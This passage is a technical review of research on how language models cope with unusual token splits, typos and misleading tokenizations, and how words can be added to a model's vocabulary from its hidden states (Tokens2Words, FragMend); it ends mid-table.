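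Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model trains on example requests and responses. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 several times, varying the procedure to find out which part of it matters. The normal procedure gave a spelling score of 0.786. Replacing the chat format with a plain "Question" and "Answer" format still worked. Removing the format, so that the response followed the request without any marker, lowered the score to 0.070. Keeping the format but filling both parts with continuous text gave 0.181.

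The model therefore seems to need training in which its answer is separate from the text before it. Zheng and colleagues propose that base and tuned models both recover the meaning of unusually split text but process it as if it were full of misspellings. They suggest that a base model continues in the same style, while a tuned model has learned to write fluently whatever the request looks like.

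They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks on common English words:

| Task | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word given in a non-canonical split, correcting any typos | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Say which of two words has a misspelling, where one is misspelled and the other only has an unusual split | 48.2% | 55.8% |

The two models were about equally good at repeating the word. The split leaves the letters intact, so a model could do this by copying them without recognizing the word. On the second task, both models scored close to chance (50%). This fits the idea that they process an unusual split like a misspelling, although a model that couldn't do the task at all would also score about 50%.

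Supervised fine-tuning also improves performance on ordinary input. Jain and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B through its training stages and found that its scores on programming problems rose together for canonical and non-canonical prompts, and that both increased sharply at supervised fine-tuning. Much of the gain on that task was therefore not specific to unusual splits.

### Losses in other languages

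English has an advantage in these experiments because it supplies much of the text from which developers build tokenizers and train models. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. They sampled from all valid splits of the whole prompt, including splits that cross the boundaries of canonical tokens. The table gives the relative loss, averaged over tasks and languages:

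| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1's losses are about twice those Zheng and colleagues found in English, though the tasks and sampling differ. As the splits became finer, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 held up comparatively well on science questions in English, Spanish, French and Russian, but declined much more in Basque and Dutch. Unusual splits can also make a model's safety training less effective.

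Random token splits lowered the scores of larger models less. On maths word problems, the score fell by 21.1% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and by 16.2% for the 14-billion-parameter version, although the two scored almost the same with standard tokenization. Robustness to unusual splits can therefore improve without an improvement on ordinary input.

The effect also appears when the model isn't generating text. Ghosh and Jyothi took the final hidden state at the last token of a sentence and searched for the sentence with the most similar state in another language. In all three models, the search found the correct translation most often with canonical input. Unusual splits reduced accuracy most in Thai and generally less in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

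Ghosh and Jyothi attribute much of the difference between languages to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical split. They test this directly with a regression on the science questions, which predicts whether a model answers correctly with a non-canonical split from whether it answered correctly with the canonical one and how fragmented the canonical one was. Each additional token per word cut the odds of a correct answer by about two-thirds in English, but by only about 13% in Basque and Italian.

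This only weakly supports the explanation, because the regression compares questions within a language, not across languages. Performance in Basque fell a great deal under unusual splits, but its link to fragmentation was one of the weakest. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate fragmentation from other influences, such as the amount of training text in each language.

A model can also look robust because its tokenizer already splits words heavily. In Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil and several other languages, Qwen3's tokenizer splits words almost into single characters, which leaves few other splits to try. A Gujarati sentence in the test set had roughly 13 valid splits under Qwen3's tokenizer and about $10^{60}$ under Gemma 3's. On science questions in Gujarati, random splits lowered Qwen3's score by 1.7 points and Gemma 3's by 4.2 points. Ghosh and Jyothi left such languages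 out of their main comparison for this reason.

Unusual splits are usually longer than canonical ones, and length alone might do harm. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with splits at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy fell by about 2.8 points on average over 24 languages. Hungarian lost 7.8 points, while English and Chinese lost almost nothing. So moving the boundaries is enough to hurt performance in most languages. But random splits with no length limit lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points even for Qwen3-8B, the model least affected on these questions. Longer splits also break up more words, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the rest of the loss comes from length or from fragmentation.

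### Training on varied splits

Exposure to many splits during training should help a model tolerate them. Ghosh and Jyothi tried this by training Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. The best-performing variant repeated each question 30 times, in groups of ten. Each group had one canonical copy, one copy split into single characters and eight copies with splits of different lengths, up to three times the canonical length. The control repeated the canonical copy 30 times.

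| Training | Canonical test | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 copies with varied splits | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

Accuracy rose by about three points on each of the three tests, averaged over all languages, even though the training questions were only in English. Most of that gain also appeared with the canonical copies, so it came largely from the additional training. The varied splits added about one point.

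Training with varied splits mainly kept the model from becoming more dependent on the canonical split. The relative loss from random splits was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after it, compared with 9.4% after training on canonical copies alone. Ghosh and Jyothi describe the method as effective against sensitivity to tokenization, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

Chai and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned Mistral-7B with BPE-dropout on tasks such as naming the fourth letter of a word. Skipping 20% of merges often gave better results than skipping none. Skipping 60% or 80% gave worse results on most tasks, possibly because the model needed more training to learn from such varied input.

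### Misspelled text

The effects of typos are harder to interpret because a changed letter can remove information. Chai and colleagues tested models from 2024, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, on text with characters inserted, deleted and replaced, or shuffled within words. Shuffling did much less harm than the other changes, which clearly lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo remained highly accurate on shuffled text. In one corrupted prompt, the expected result "5" became "H5", so a model could fail because the problem itself was damaged.

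Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, used milder errors on newer models. They changed one letter in 10% of the words, either to a neighbouring key on the keyboard or by swapping it with the letter next to it. The scores are averages over four reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | No errors | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
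| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length before answering increased its losses. Adding filler words such as "um" also makes the prompt longer, but it had little effect on the open models.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation causes the losses. To control for length, they compared typos with neutral padding that added the same number of tokens, using Llama-3.1-8B on 500 maths problems. Accuracy was 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with swapped letters. Compared with padding, the model solved only ten fewer problems with keyboard errors, and ten more with swapped letters. The typos also did much less damage than in the main experiment, where the same error rate on the same benchmark lowered this model's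 accuracy from 69.8% to 51.8% and 42.0%.

The stronger evidence is a regression over 4,160 examples, in which fragmentation predicted wrong answers even after controlling for added tokens. But text with more typos has both more fragments and more wrong letters, and the regression doesn't separate their effects.

Zheng and colleagues' splits leave every letter in place. On the same maths benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.7 points when these random splits affected the whole prompt. With typos in only a tenth of the words, it lost 18 to 28 points. The two experiments used different prompts and had different starting scores, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that wrong letters do more harm than unusual splits. Zhu and colleagues also found that numbers were the main source of failures on these problems. A reader can work out a misspelled "metal" from the rest of the sentence, but the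 rest of the prompt may not show what a damaged number was.

In other recent tests, too, the harm depended on the task and the language. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models on typos simulated for the keyboards of many languages. Typos hurt performance most on tasks that require reasoning or writing, and less on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models were generally more robust in languages with a lot of training text. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), typos in every second to fourth word lowered three models' scores on legal questions by different amounts, possibly enough to change their ranking, though the evidence is preliminary.

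Some typing errors barely affect models' scores. Japanese writers type the sound of a word and choose the written characters from a list, so they sometimes pick a wrong word with the same sound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) found that such errors lowered the average score on a general knowledge test from 56.3% to 55.8%, while replaced characters lowered it to 49.4%. The individual models' scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a sample of 128 questions, so the half-point drop is less than one question per model.

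### When the canonical split misleads

A tokenizer can also split a correctly written sentence into tokens that don't match its words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the tokenizer's merges determine the token boundaries, regardless of what the sentence means.

*Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example 多吃葡萄牙会疼, which means "if you eat a lot of grapes, your teeth will hurt". The words for grapes (葡萄) and teeth (牙) together form 葡萄牙, "Portugal", which has its own token in the vocabulary of the Chinese model Yi. The tokenizer can therefore give the model a token for Portugal and none for grapes or teeth. To interpret the sentence correctly, the model has to recover the two words from that one token, which is the reverse of detokenization.

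Wang and colleagues wrote 44 such questions in Chinese and 14 in English. Because English has spaces, they usually had to leave one out, as in "movestable" for "moves table". They chose the words from the vocabularies of particular open models, but other models also found the questions difficult. GPT-4 got 50.0% of the Chinese questions and 57.1% of the English ones wrong, and GPT-4o got 61.4% and 64.3% wrong. With only 14 English questions, one answer changes the error rate by about seven percentage points.

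Wang and colleagues also built a larger Chinese set automatically. A program searched the vocabulary of Qwen-7B for pairs of words that form a misleading token where they meet, and found about 1.76 million. GPT-4 wrote sentences and questions for 8,000 of them. The researchers kept those in which the misleading token appeared both in the tokenized sentence and in a model's answer, then selected 231 by hand. Error rates on this set ranged from 22% to 80%.

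These rates measure how hard the selected questions are and don't show how often misleading splits occur in ordinary text. The selection favoured questions that a model had already answered wrongly, and some of the sentences may be awkward for human readers too. A better control would give the model the same sentence with the correct split, which is possible because models accept any valid sequence of tokens.

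One comparison holds the split constant, because Qwen-7B and the much larger Qwen1.5-72B have the same Chinese vocabulary. On the automatic set, the smaller model got 80% of the questions wrong and the larger one 40%. Wang and colleagues checked the questions that only the larger model answered correctly and found that both models had received the same misleading tokens. The larger model must therefore have used the rest of the sentence to recover the intended words after tokenization.

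## What happens inside a model that reads single characters or typos

A model given text split into single characters might work with the letters directly or first rebuild the tokens it normally receives. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* presents evidence that Gemma-2-9B-It, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rebuild the tokens. The experiments used multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

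### The recovery score

The researchers list the distinct canonical tokens of a question, the set $\mathcal{T}$. They run the model on the same question as single characters and, at each layer $\ell$, compare the hidden state at every position with the model's input embeddings. The five best-matching tokens at each position go into a second set, $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$. The recovery score is the share of canonical tokens that appear anywhere in that set:

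$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Take "What is natural gas?", which has 20 characters including spaces, and suppose its canonical tokens are What, _is, _natural, _gas and the question mark. With invented readouts for one layer, the score works like this:

| Canonical token | Position with the token in its top five | Counts for the score | Counts if the position must be in the word |
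|---|---|---|---|
| What | "t" of "What" | yes | yes |
| _is | "s" of "is" | yes | yes |
| _natural | none | no | no |
| _gas | "l" of "natural" | yes | no |
| ? | "?" | yes | yes |

The score is 4/5, or 80%. This counts "_gas", although the model has not yet read any letter of that word and may only have predicted it from "natural". The score under the stricter rule is 60%, which still counts the question mark, a single character to begin with.

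When the researchers applied the stricter rule to all their data, the scores fell only slightly and the pattern across layers stayed the same, so matches at the wrong position are not a serious problem. The pattern also stayed the same when they counted anything from the single best match to the top 20, and when they split the text into random pieces instead of characters.

Gemma 2 uses the same table for its input and output embeddings, so decoding a hidden state with that table can return either the word the model has just read or the one it expects next. Because Qwen2.5-7B has separate tables, its scores are not strictly comparable with Gemma's.

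### Recovery and accuracy

Gemma recovers most tokens in its early layers and keeps them readable through the rest of the network. Llama recovers about a quarter of them early and most of the rest only after a sharp rise in the middle to late layers. The table gives each model's highest score across layers on ARC-Easy, alongside its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, canonical tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery score |
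|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Recovery scores don't explain why Qwen is more robust than Llama. Llama has the higher score on all four benchmarks, yet it loses 31 to 36 points where Qwen loses 2 to 9. Qwen's score is 86% for two-character tokens but only 39% for those with five or more characters, which include most of the words that carry a question's meaning. Since Qwen still answers 93% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, it probably represents many long words in a form that this readout misses.

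The researchers argue that early recovery matters more than the highest score. Smaller models from the same family recover less in their early layers and also lose more accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B loses 24.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the 3B version, and Gemma-2-2B loses 33.7. But smaller models are worse in many other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of recovery. Mistral-7B is a clear exception. Its recovery curve resembles Qwen2.5-7B's, but it loses 58.4 points on ARC-Easy and ends at 25.1%, about what guessing among four options would give. The researchers acknowledge that no single design feature they examined explains the differences between families.

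### Removing the word, or keeping its letters apart

To test whether the models use the recovered words, the researchers removed them. For a canonical token $t$ with output embedding $w_t$, they changed the hidden state at each of the word's character positions to

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w_t \rangle\, w_t$$

The removal started at a chosen layer and continued through every later layer. Starting in the early layers, where words first become readable, lowered accuracy substantially in all three models. Later starts did less damage, and after some depth they did almost none. In Llama, removing the quarter of tokens that appear early was very harmful, but removal that began after the late rise made little difference, so the late rise may be irrelevant to the answer.

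The formula removes exactly the component along $w_t$ only if $w_t$ has length one, and the paper doesn't state that the researchers normalized it. Otherwise, each application multiplies that component by $1 - \lVert w_t \rVert^2$. An embedding of length 0.5 would leave 75% of the component, and one of length 2 would reverse its sign and triple its size. This error would compound because the operation repeats at every later layer, so it would do the most harm when the intervention starts early. The code may normalize the vectors, since the accompanying text describes a projection.

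Another problem in Qwen is that the recovery score uses input embeddings but the removal uses output embeddings. In a model with separate tables for the two, the experiment therefore removes a different direction from the one the score detected. The main experiment doesn't include a control that removes the direction of an unrelated word, which would have helped with both problems.

The second intervention blocks attention among the characters of a word, again from a chosen layer onward, without editing the hidden states directly. Characters can still attend to the rest of the text. Accuracy fell substantially when the blocking began in the early layers and much less when it began later. Blocking this attention in only the first five layers also lowered the recovery score in every model and on every benchmark. This intervention gives better evidence for assembly than the first because it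 doesn't depend on choosing the right direction for each word. As printed, however, the mask also stops each character from attending to itself, which may hurt performance for reasons unrelated to assembly.

When the model read a question about the capital of France as single characters, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. Blocking attention only among the six letters of "France" lowered that probability to 0.18, followed by Rome at 0.17, Berlin at 0.12 and Madrid at 0.07. The model still favored capitals but could no longer reliably identify the country. Later positions could still attend to all six letters, so access to the individual letters was not enough to identify it reliably.

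### Words with scrambled letters

A word split into single characters still has its letters in the right order. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead scrambled the inner letters of words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and gave them to instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. They used words of at least ten letters that normally have their own token. At each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the scrambled word's last token and the hidden state of the intact word.

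The two states start out unrelated and become more similar with depth. When a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, the similarity was nearly perfect by the last layer. When all of them were scrambled, it reached only about 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words declined in the later layers, which Wang, Gu and colleagues interpret as the model treating them as different words.

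A similarity of 0.5 may mean the model recovered very little. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, failed splits still had an average similarity of 0.44 near the end of Llama-2-7b, although the two results come from different models and inputs.

Wang, Gu and colleagues also replaced some or all of the other words in the sentence with underscores, which barely changed the similarity. Kaplan and colleagues had found that context added little when Llama-2-7b identified split words. The letters thus seem to provide most of the information. Some attention heads attend particularly to the pieces of the scrambled word, and more heads do so as the scrambling gets worse.

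### Typo neurons and typo heads

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) looked for components that respond specifically to typos. The researchers tested ten Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and the researchers kept the definitions it answered correctly. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of each definition.

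"Youneg" becomes two tokens, "you" and "neg", while "young" is one. A neuron that fires more on "youneg" might therefore respond only to the extra token. To separate the two effects, Tsuji and colleagues added a third version in which the correctly spelled word has the same number of tokens as the typo, such as "y" and "oung". With $s_n$ as a neuron's average activation on each version, its typo score is

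$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

A neuron with activations of 0.2 on clean text, 0.7 on split text and 0.8 on typos scores only 0.1, because most of its response is to the split. The researchers call the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

Many of these neurons are in the first fifth of the layers in Gemma 2 and in the last fifth in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and all the models also have many in between. Tsuji and colleagues infer that Gemma 2 corrects typos during detokenization, that the other two families do so when they turn words back into tokens, and that the middle layers use the wider context. They take the role of the late layers from Elhage and colleagues, and the other two roles from Lad and colleagues' four-stage account. They measured where the neurons are but didn't test what kind of context the neurons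 use.

Setting the typo neurons to zero lowered accuracy more than doing the same to random neurons:

| Model | Text | All neurons intact | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 2B | One typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One typo | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Clean | 100% | 99% | 92% |
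| Qwen 2.5 14B | One typo | 95% | 94% | 82% |

In seven of the ten models, removing these neurons lowered accuracy on clean text at least as much as on text with typos. Only three Qwen models, including the one in the table, showed the larger drop on text with typos that we would expect if the neurons mainly corrected typos. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the neurons also contribute to general language processing.

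Their method also can't separate neurons that help to correct a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs. To investigate, they compared 100 definitions that Gemma 2 answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. In the 9B and 27B models, the early layers had more typo neurons when the answer was wrong, which is some evidence against the idea that these neurons repair words. But in all three Gemma 2 sizes, typo neurons between 20% and 40% of the way through the network were more common when the answer was right.

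The evidence for typo heads is weaker. Tsuji and colleagues measured how far each head's attention is from an even spread over all tokens, and found that the heads that change most on typos spread their attention more widely. But in Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on clean definitions was 69% with these heads switched off and 35% with the same number of random heads switched off. In the Llama models, switching off either group reduced accuracy to 18% or less. The researchers take the Gemma result to mean that many heads in larger models cooperate to correct typos. The heads they identified could equally well have no special role in correcting typos.

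### Whether later layers undo the damage

If a model repairs a typo, its hidden states should become more like those for the clean text from layer to layer. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured this in five models with six kinds of error, including typos, scanning errors and homophones. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over all positions in each text and calculated one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and damaged averages.

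In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the difference started large and had shrunk by 20–60% by the final layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth, except for homophones. Three studies using different measures, including this one, have now found that Gemma 2 handles unusual input mostly in its early layers, and that Llama and Qwen do so later or less completely.

This does not mean Gemma copes better. For three kinds of typo, the final difference was about five times as large in Llama-3-8B as in Phi-3.5, yet Llama still answered 87% to 90% of the questions it had got right on clean text, while Phi answered only 60% to 72%. Measurements inside a model, including the recovery score, do not predict which model will make fewer mistakes.

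Labiosa and colleagues also patched clean hidden states into runs on damaged text, one layer at a time. This rescued the most answers at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3-8B. Patching in the other three models was too unreliable to support conclusions. An early patch gives all the later layers clean input, so its success shows that the damage enters early and spreads, but not that early layers normally repair it.

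When the researchers tried to repair the model by training small additions to its weights in these early layers, performance got worse because the additions also changed how it processed clean text. Additions in the deepest layers did the least harm, but any gains were small.

The hidden states can also keep a trace of the typo. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, studied Korean, where each syllable block consists of several letters and a wrong keystroke can change or break up a block. In four models, a linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token distinguished questions with typos from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.905 to 0.943, when tested on a kind of typo absent from its training data. The typos shifted the hidden states in a similar direction whether the model's answer was right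 or wrong, so a model can answer correctly without removing the signs of the error. However, the clean examples all had canonical splits, so the probe may partly detect unusual token sequences.

### The connection to ordinary word assembly

Reading single characters seems to work like ordinary word assembly with more pieces. In both cases, attention within the word matters most in the early layers, and the whole word then becomes readable from the hidden states. The two processes also happen at similar depths. In Llama-2-7b, six-token words took until layer 6 to assemble, and blocking attention in the first five layers disrupted the recovery of words from characters. But no experiment has shown that the same heads are involved in both. One test would be to switch off the three heads in Llama-2-7b that carry the first piece of a split word and check whether the model can still recover words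 from single characters.

Typos are harder to explain in the same way. Some of the pieces the model has to assemble are wrong, and Kaplan and colleagues could read the correct word from the hidden state about half as often as for a correctly spelled word with an unusual split. Tsuji and colleagues decided against decoding the hidden states because a model might ignore the misspelled word and work out the answer from the rest of the definition. A correct answer would then not be evidence that the model had assembled the intended word.

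## Adding words to a model's vocabulary from its own hidden states

If a single hidden state can represent a whole word, a developer could store that vector in the embedding table and give the word its own token. Texts would then require fewer tokens and less computation. Adding these tokens also tests whether the model has an implicit vocabulary, because it has to use each new vector in ordinary text.

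### Languages that take ten times as many tokens

Processing more tokens takes more computation, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compares how many tokens Qwen3's tokenizer produces for the same texts across 111 languages. Vietnamese takes 1.43 times as many tokens as English, Hungarian 2.13, Hindi 4.46, Gujarati 6.80, Burmese 9.02 and Odia, a language of eastern India, 9.79. The texts have roughly the same number of characters in almost all of these languages, so length does not explain the gap.

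This problem is called token over-fragmentation. Most of the text used to build a tokenizer is in Latin script, so other scripts get fewer merges, and a character without its own token is split into several byte tokens. Script predicts the ratio better than the amount of available text does. Hindi has plenty of text but a much higher ratio than many smaller Latin-script languages. Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, also do worse than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't support.

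A larger vocabulary would help, but *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) points out that the added parameters matter more in smaller models. The embedding table and output matrix are a negligible share of a large cloud model's parameters. Models that run on a user's device have less room, so developers usually give them compact vocabularies for a chosen set of languages and accept fragmentation elsewhere.

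### From a hidden state to a new token

Kaplan and colleagues developed a method for adding words to an existing model, which later papers call Tokens2Words. Each new word needs an input embedding, which the model reads, and an output vector, which the model uses to score the word as a possible next token. The method has three steps:

1. **Find a vector for the word.** Run the word through the model and use Patchscopes to decode the hidden state at its last token after every layer. Keep the state $r$ from the earliest layer $\ell$ at which the model writes out the whole word. If no layer works, leave the word out.
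2. **Map it to the embeddings.** Run each token $t$ of the original vocabulary through the model alone and record its state $h_\ell(t)$ after the same layer. Then find the orthogonal matrix that best turns these states into the tokens' embeddings $e_t$:

$$T_{\ell,E} = \arg\min_{T^\top T = I} \sum_{t} \lVert T\,h_\ell(t) - e_t \rVert^2$$

A second matrix, $T_{\ell,U}$, does the same for the output vectors. Applying the two matrices to $r$ gives a first version of the new word's entries, $\hat e$ and $\hat u$.

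3. **Refine the result.** Adjust all the new entries with two further matrices, which start at zero:

$$e = \hat e + W_E\,\hat e, \qquad u = \hat u + W_U\,\hat u$$

The second step is a Procrustes fit, the same kind of rotation Peng and colleagues used to match summed pieces to whole words. If the states after layer 5 were just the embeddings rotated by 90 degrees, the fit would rotate them back. The fit uses only words that already have a token, so it depends on new words lying in the same arrangement. Kaplan and colleagues also rescale the vectors to the typical size of the original embeddings.

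They describe the method as finetuning-free because the model's own weights stay frozen. But the third step does involve training. In Llama-2-7b, $W_E$ and $W_U$ together have about 34 million weights, and the researchers trained them on 20 million tokens from the target corpus. (A footnote gives 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens, which would be about five million.)

### Results on three kinds of text

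Kaplan and colleagues tried to add every multi-token word that occurred at least once in a test set from English Wikipedia, five times in one from PubMed biomedical abstracts, or 50 times in one from Arabic Wikipedia. They then measured how often Llama-2-7b's top prediction for the next token was right. The baseline averaged the embeddings of each new word's pieces, did the same for their output vectors, and then applied the same refinement.

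| | English Wikipedia | PubMed | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words added | 10,100 | 5,400 | 700 |
| Reduction in tokens | 10.5% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| Accuracy on all words, original model | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy on all words, Tokens2Words | 51.9% | 51.1% | 53.2% |
| Accuracy on all words, average of pieces | 47.3% | 47.9% | 21.1% |
| Added words predicted by their new token, Tokens2Words | 17.1% | 18.0% | 40.2% |
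| Added words predicted by their new token, average of pieces | 7.1% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

Tokens2Words lost less than one point of accuracy overall, while the baseline lost four to five points in English and 32 in Arabic. Accuracy on the added words alone fell somewhat more in English, from 32.2% to 28.4% on Wikipedia and from 28.0% to 25.9% on PubMed, and was unchanged on Arabic Wikipedia. These figures for the added words also count a prediction as correct if the model chose the word's old first piece.

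The researchers chose the words from the same test sets on which they measured the token savings, so the savings apply to favourable text. A vocabulary chosen in advance would miss some words in any new document. The Arabic figure also depends on about 700 very frequent words, because most of the Arabic candidates could not be decoded.

The comparison with this baseline is good evidence that the starting vector matters, because both methods used the same refinement. But an average ignores the order of the pieces, so two words made of the same pieces in a different order get the same vector, and no refinement matrix can separate them. Tokens2Words could therefore beat this baseline by preserving the order, even if the hidden state does not correspond to a stored word.

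### Choosing which words to add

Developers usually choose new tokens by frequency, for example by continuing byte-pair encoding on text in the target language. Mehta and colleagues compared this with Tokens2Words in fourteen languages, half of them written in Latin script. They mainly used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Both methods used the same small samples of 1,000 or 10,000 text sequences, and neither could add more items than Tokens2Words had decoded.

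For five badly fragmented languages, the researchers plotted the tokens saved against the share of the original performance that remained. Tokens2Words gave a better trade-off than byte-pair encoding did with any number of added items they tried. It was still better when they started its words from the average of their pieces, as they had for the byte-pair items, so its advantage came at least partly from the choice of words. With the larger sample, byte-pair encoding sometimes saved more tokens than Tokens2Words, but performance could then drop sharply, by as much as 60 points on a topic classification test in Odia.

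The methods in this comparison differ in both how they choose entries and what kind of entries they add. Tokens2Words adds whole words, while byte-pair encoding also adds fragments that occur in many unrelated words and so need vectors that work in all of them. Tokens2Words also relies partly on frequency, because Mehta and colleagues considered only words that occurred at least five times. A comparison with equally frequent whole words that had not passed the decoding test would show whether choosing words by decoding helps.

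### Choosing the starting vectors

Mehta and colleagues also compared ways of initializing the same set of new words. They then trained only the new entries, in three passes over the samples. For Odia, each pass over the larger samples covered about 39 million tokens.

For most languages in non-Latin scripts, the Tokens2Words vectors gave the best scores on topic classification and on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test. In several of these languages they beat the other methods by about 20 points. For languages in Latin script, averaging the vectors of a word's pieces worked best. This may be because the words have fewer and more meaningful pieces, so the average is already a reasonable guess at the word's vector.

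Tokens2Words did poorly in languages that Qwen3 does not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to weaker hidden states in languages the model was not explicitly trained on. This would be expected if detokenization depends on words the model has learned, since the method can only reuse what the early layers already do.

The advantage was less clear when the model had to write in the target language. The researchers had GPT-5.5 rate translations from English on a five-point scale. The original model's average ratings ranged from 3.15 in Burmese to 4.16 in Hindi, and the table shows how many points each method lost compared with it:

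| Language | Points lost, Tokens2Words | Points lost, average of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Hindi | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Serbian | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Gujarati | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Odia | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Burmese | 0.43 | 0.21 |

In Odia and Burmese, the two most fragmented languages, the average of the pieces did better. Character overlap with reference translations ranked the methods the same way for these two languages. Mehta and colleagues put little weight on either measure, partly because the judge's ratings of Gujarati translations agreed poorly with those of human experts. Still, the 20-point gains come from tests in which the model reads text and picks an answer, so they may not carry over to writing.

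### Subword detokenization and FragMend

Tokens2Words can only add whole words that occur in the sample, which limits how many tokens it can save. Among 1,000 Burmese sequences, only 193 words occurred at least five times. Burmese writing does not regularly put spaces between words, so a search for strings between spaces finds few words.

To find more candidates, Mehta and colleagues looked for units smaller than a word. Qwen3's tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". They could decode the hidden state at "ay" as "Lay" after the first layer, and the state at "la" as "Layla" after the fifth. They found similar sequences in several languages, including English and Gujarati, and call the effect subword detokenization. They interpret this as evidence that models build words by progressively merging pieces into larger ones.

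The hidden state at "ay" is the same whether or not "la" follows, so the model may just be assembling the text it has read so far. Finding "Lay" there does not show that the model uses it to build "Layla". The patching experiments in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* are better evidence of such use, because they showed that the middle positions of longer words pass on information about the first piece. The decoding test is also lenient, because it only requires the model's output to begin with the right string. A model that guessed "Layla" from "L" and "ay" would get credit for "Lay".

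FragMend, the method that Mehta and colleagues built on this observation, tests every run of tokens within a word. For "Layla" these are "Lay", "ayla" and the whole name. A fragment can occur in many words, with a different hidden state each time. The researchers tried averaging these states, but got somewhat better results by using the one that decoded at the earliest layer. If the fragment is also a word on its own, they prefer the state from the whole word.

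Adding fragments can also make tokenization worse. In common software, the tokenizer looks for added items before it applies its ordinary merges. Suppose it normally splits "development" into "deve", "lop" and "ment", and someone adds "elop". The tokenizer now takes out "elop" first and splits the rest into "de", "v" and "ment", which makes four tokens instead of three. To limit this, Mehta and colleagues dropped items shorter than three characters. Dropping them raised reading comprehension scores by up to 15 points and barely changed the number of tokens saved.

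From 1,000 sequences, FragMend added two to three times as many vocabulary items as Tokens2Words, and it saved up to three times as many tokens in low-resource languages such as Burmese. The table shows how FragMend affected Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores with the researchers' preferred settings.

| Language | Topic test, original | Topic test, Tokens2Words | Topic test, FragMend | Reading test, original | Reading test, Tokens2Words | Reading test, FragMend |
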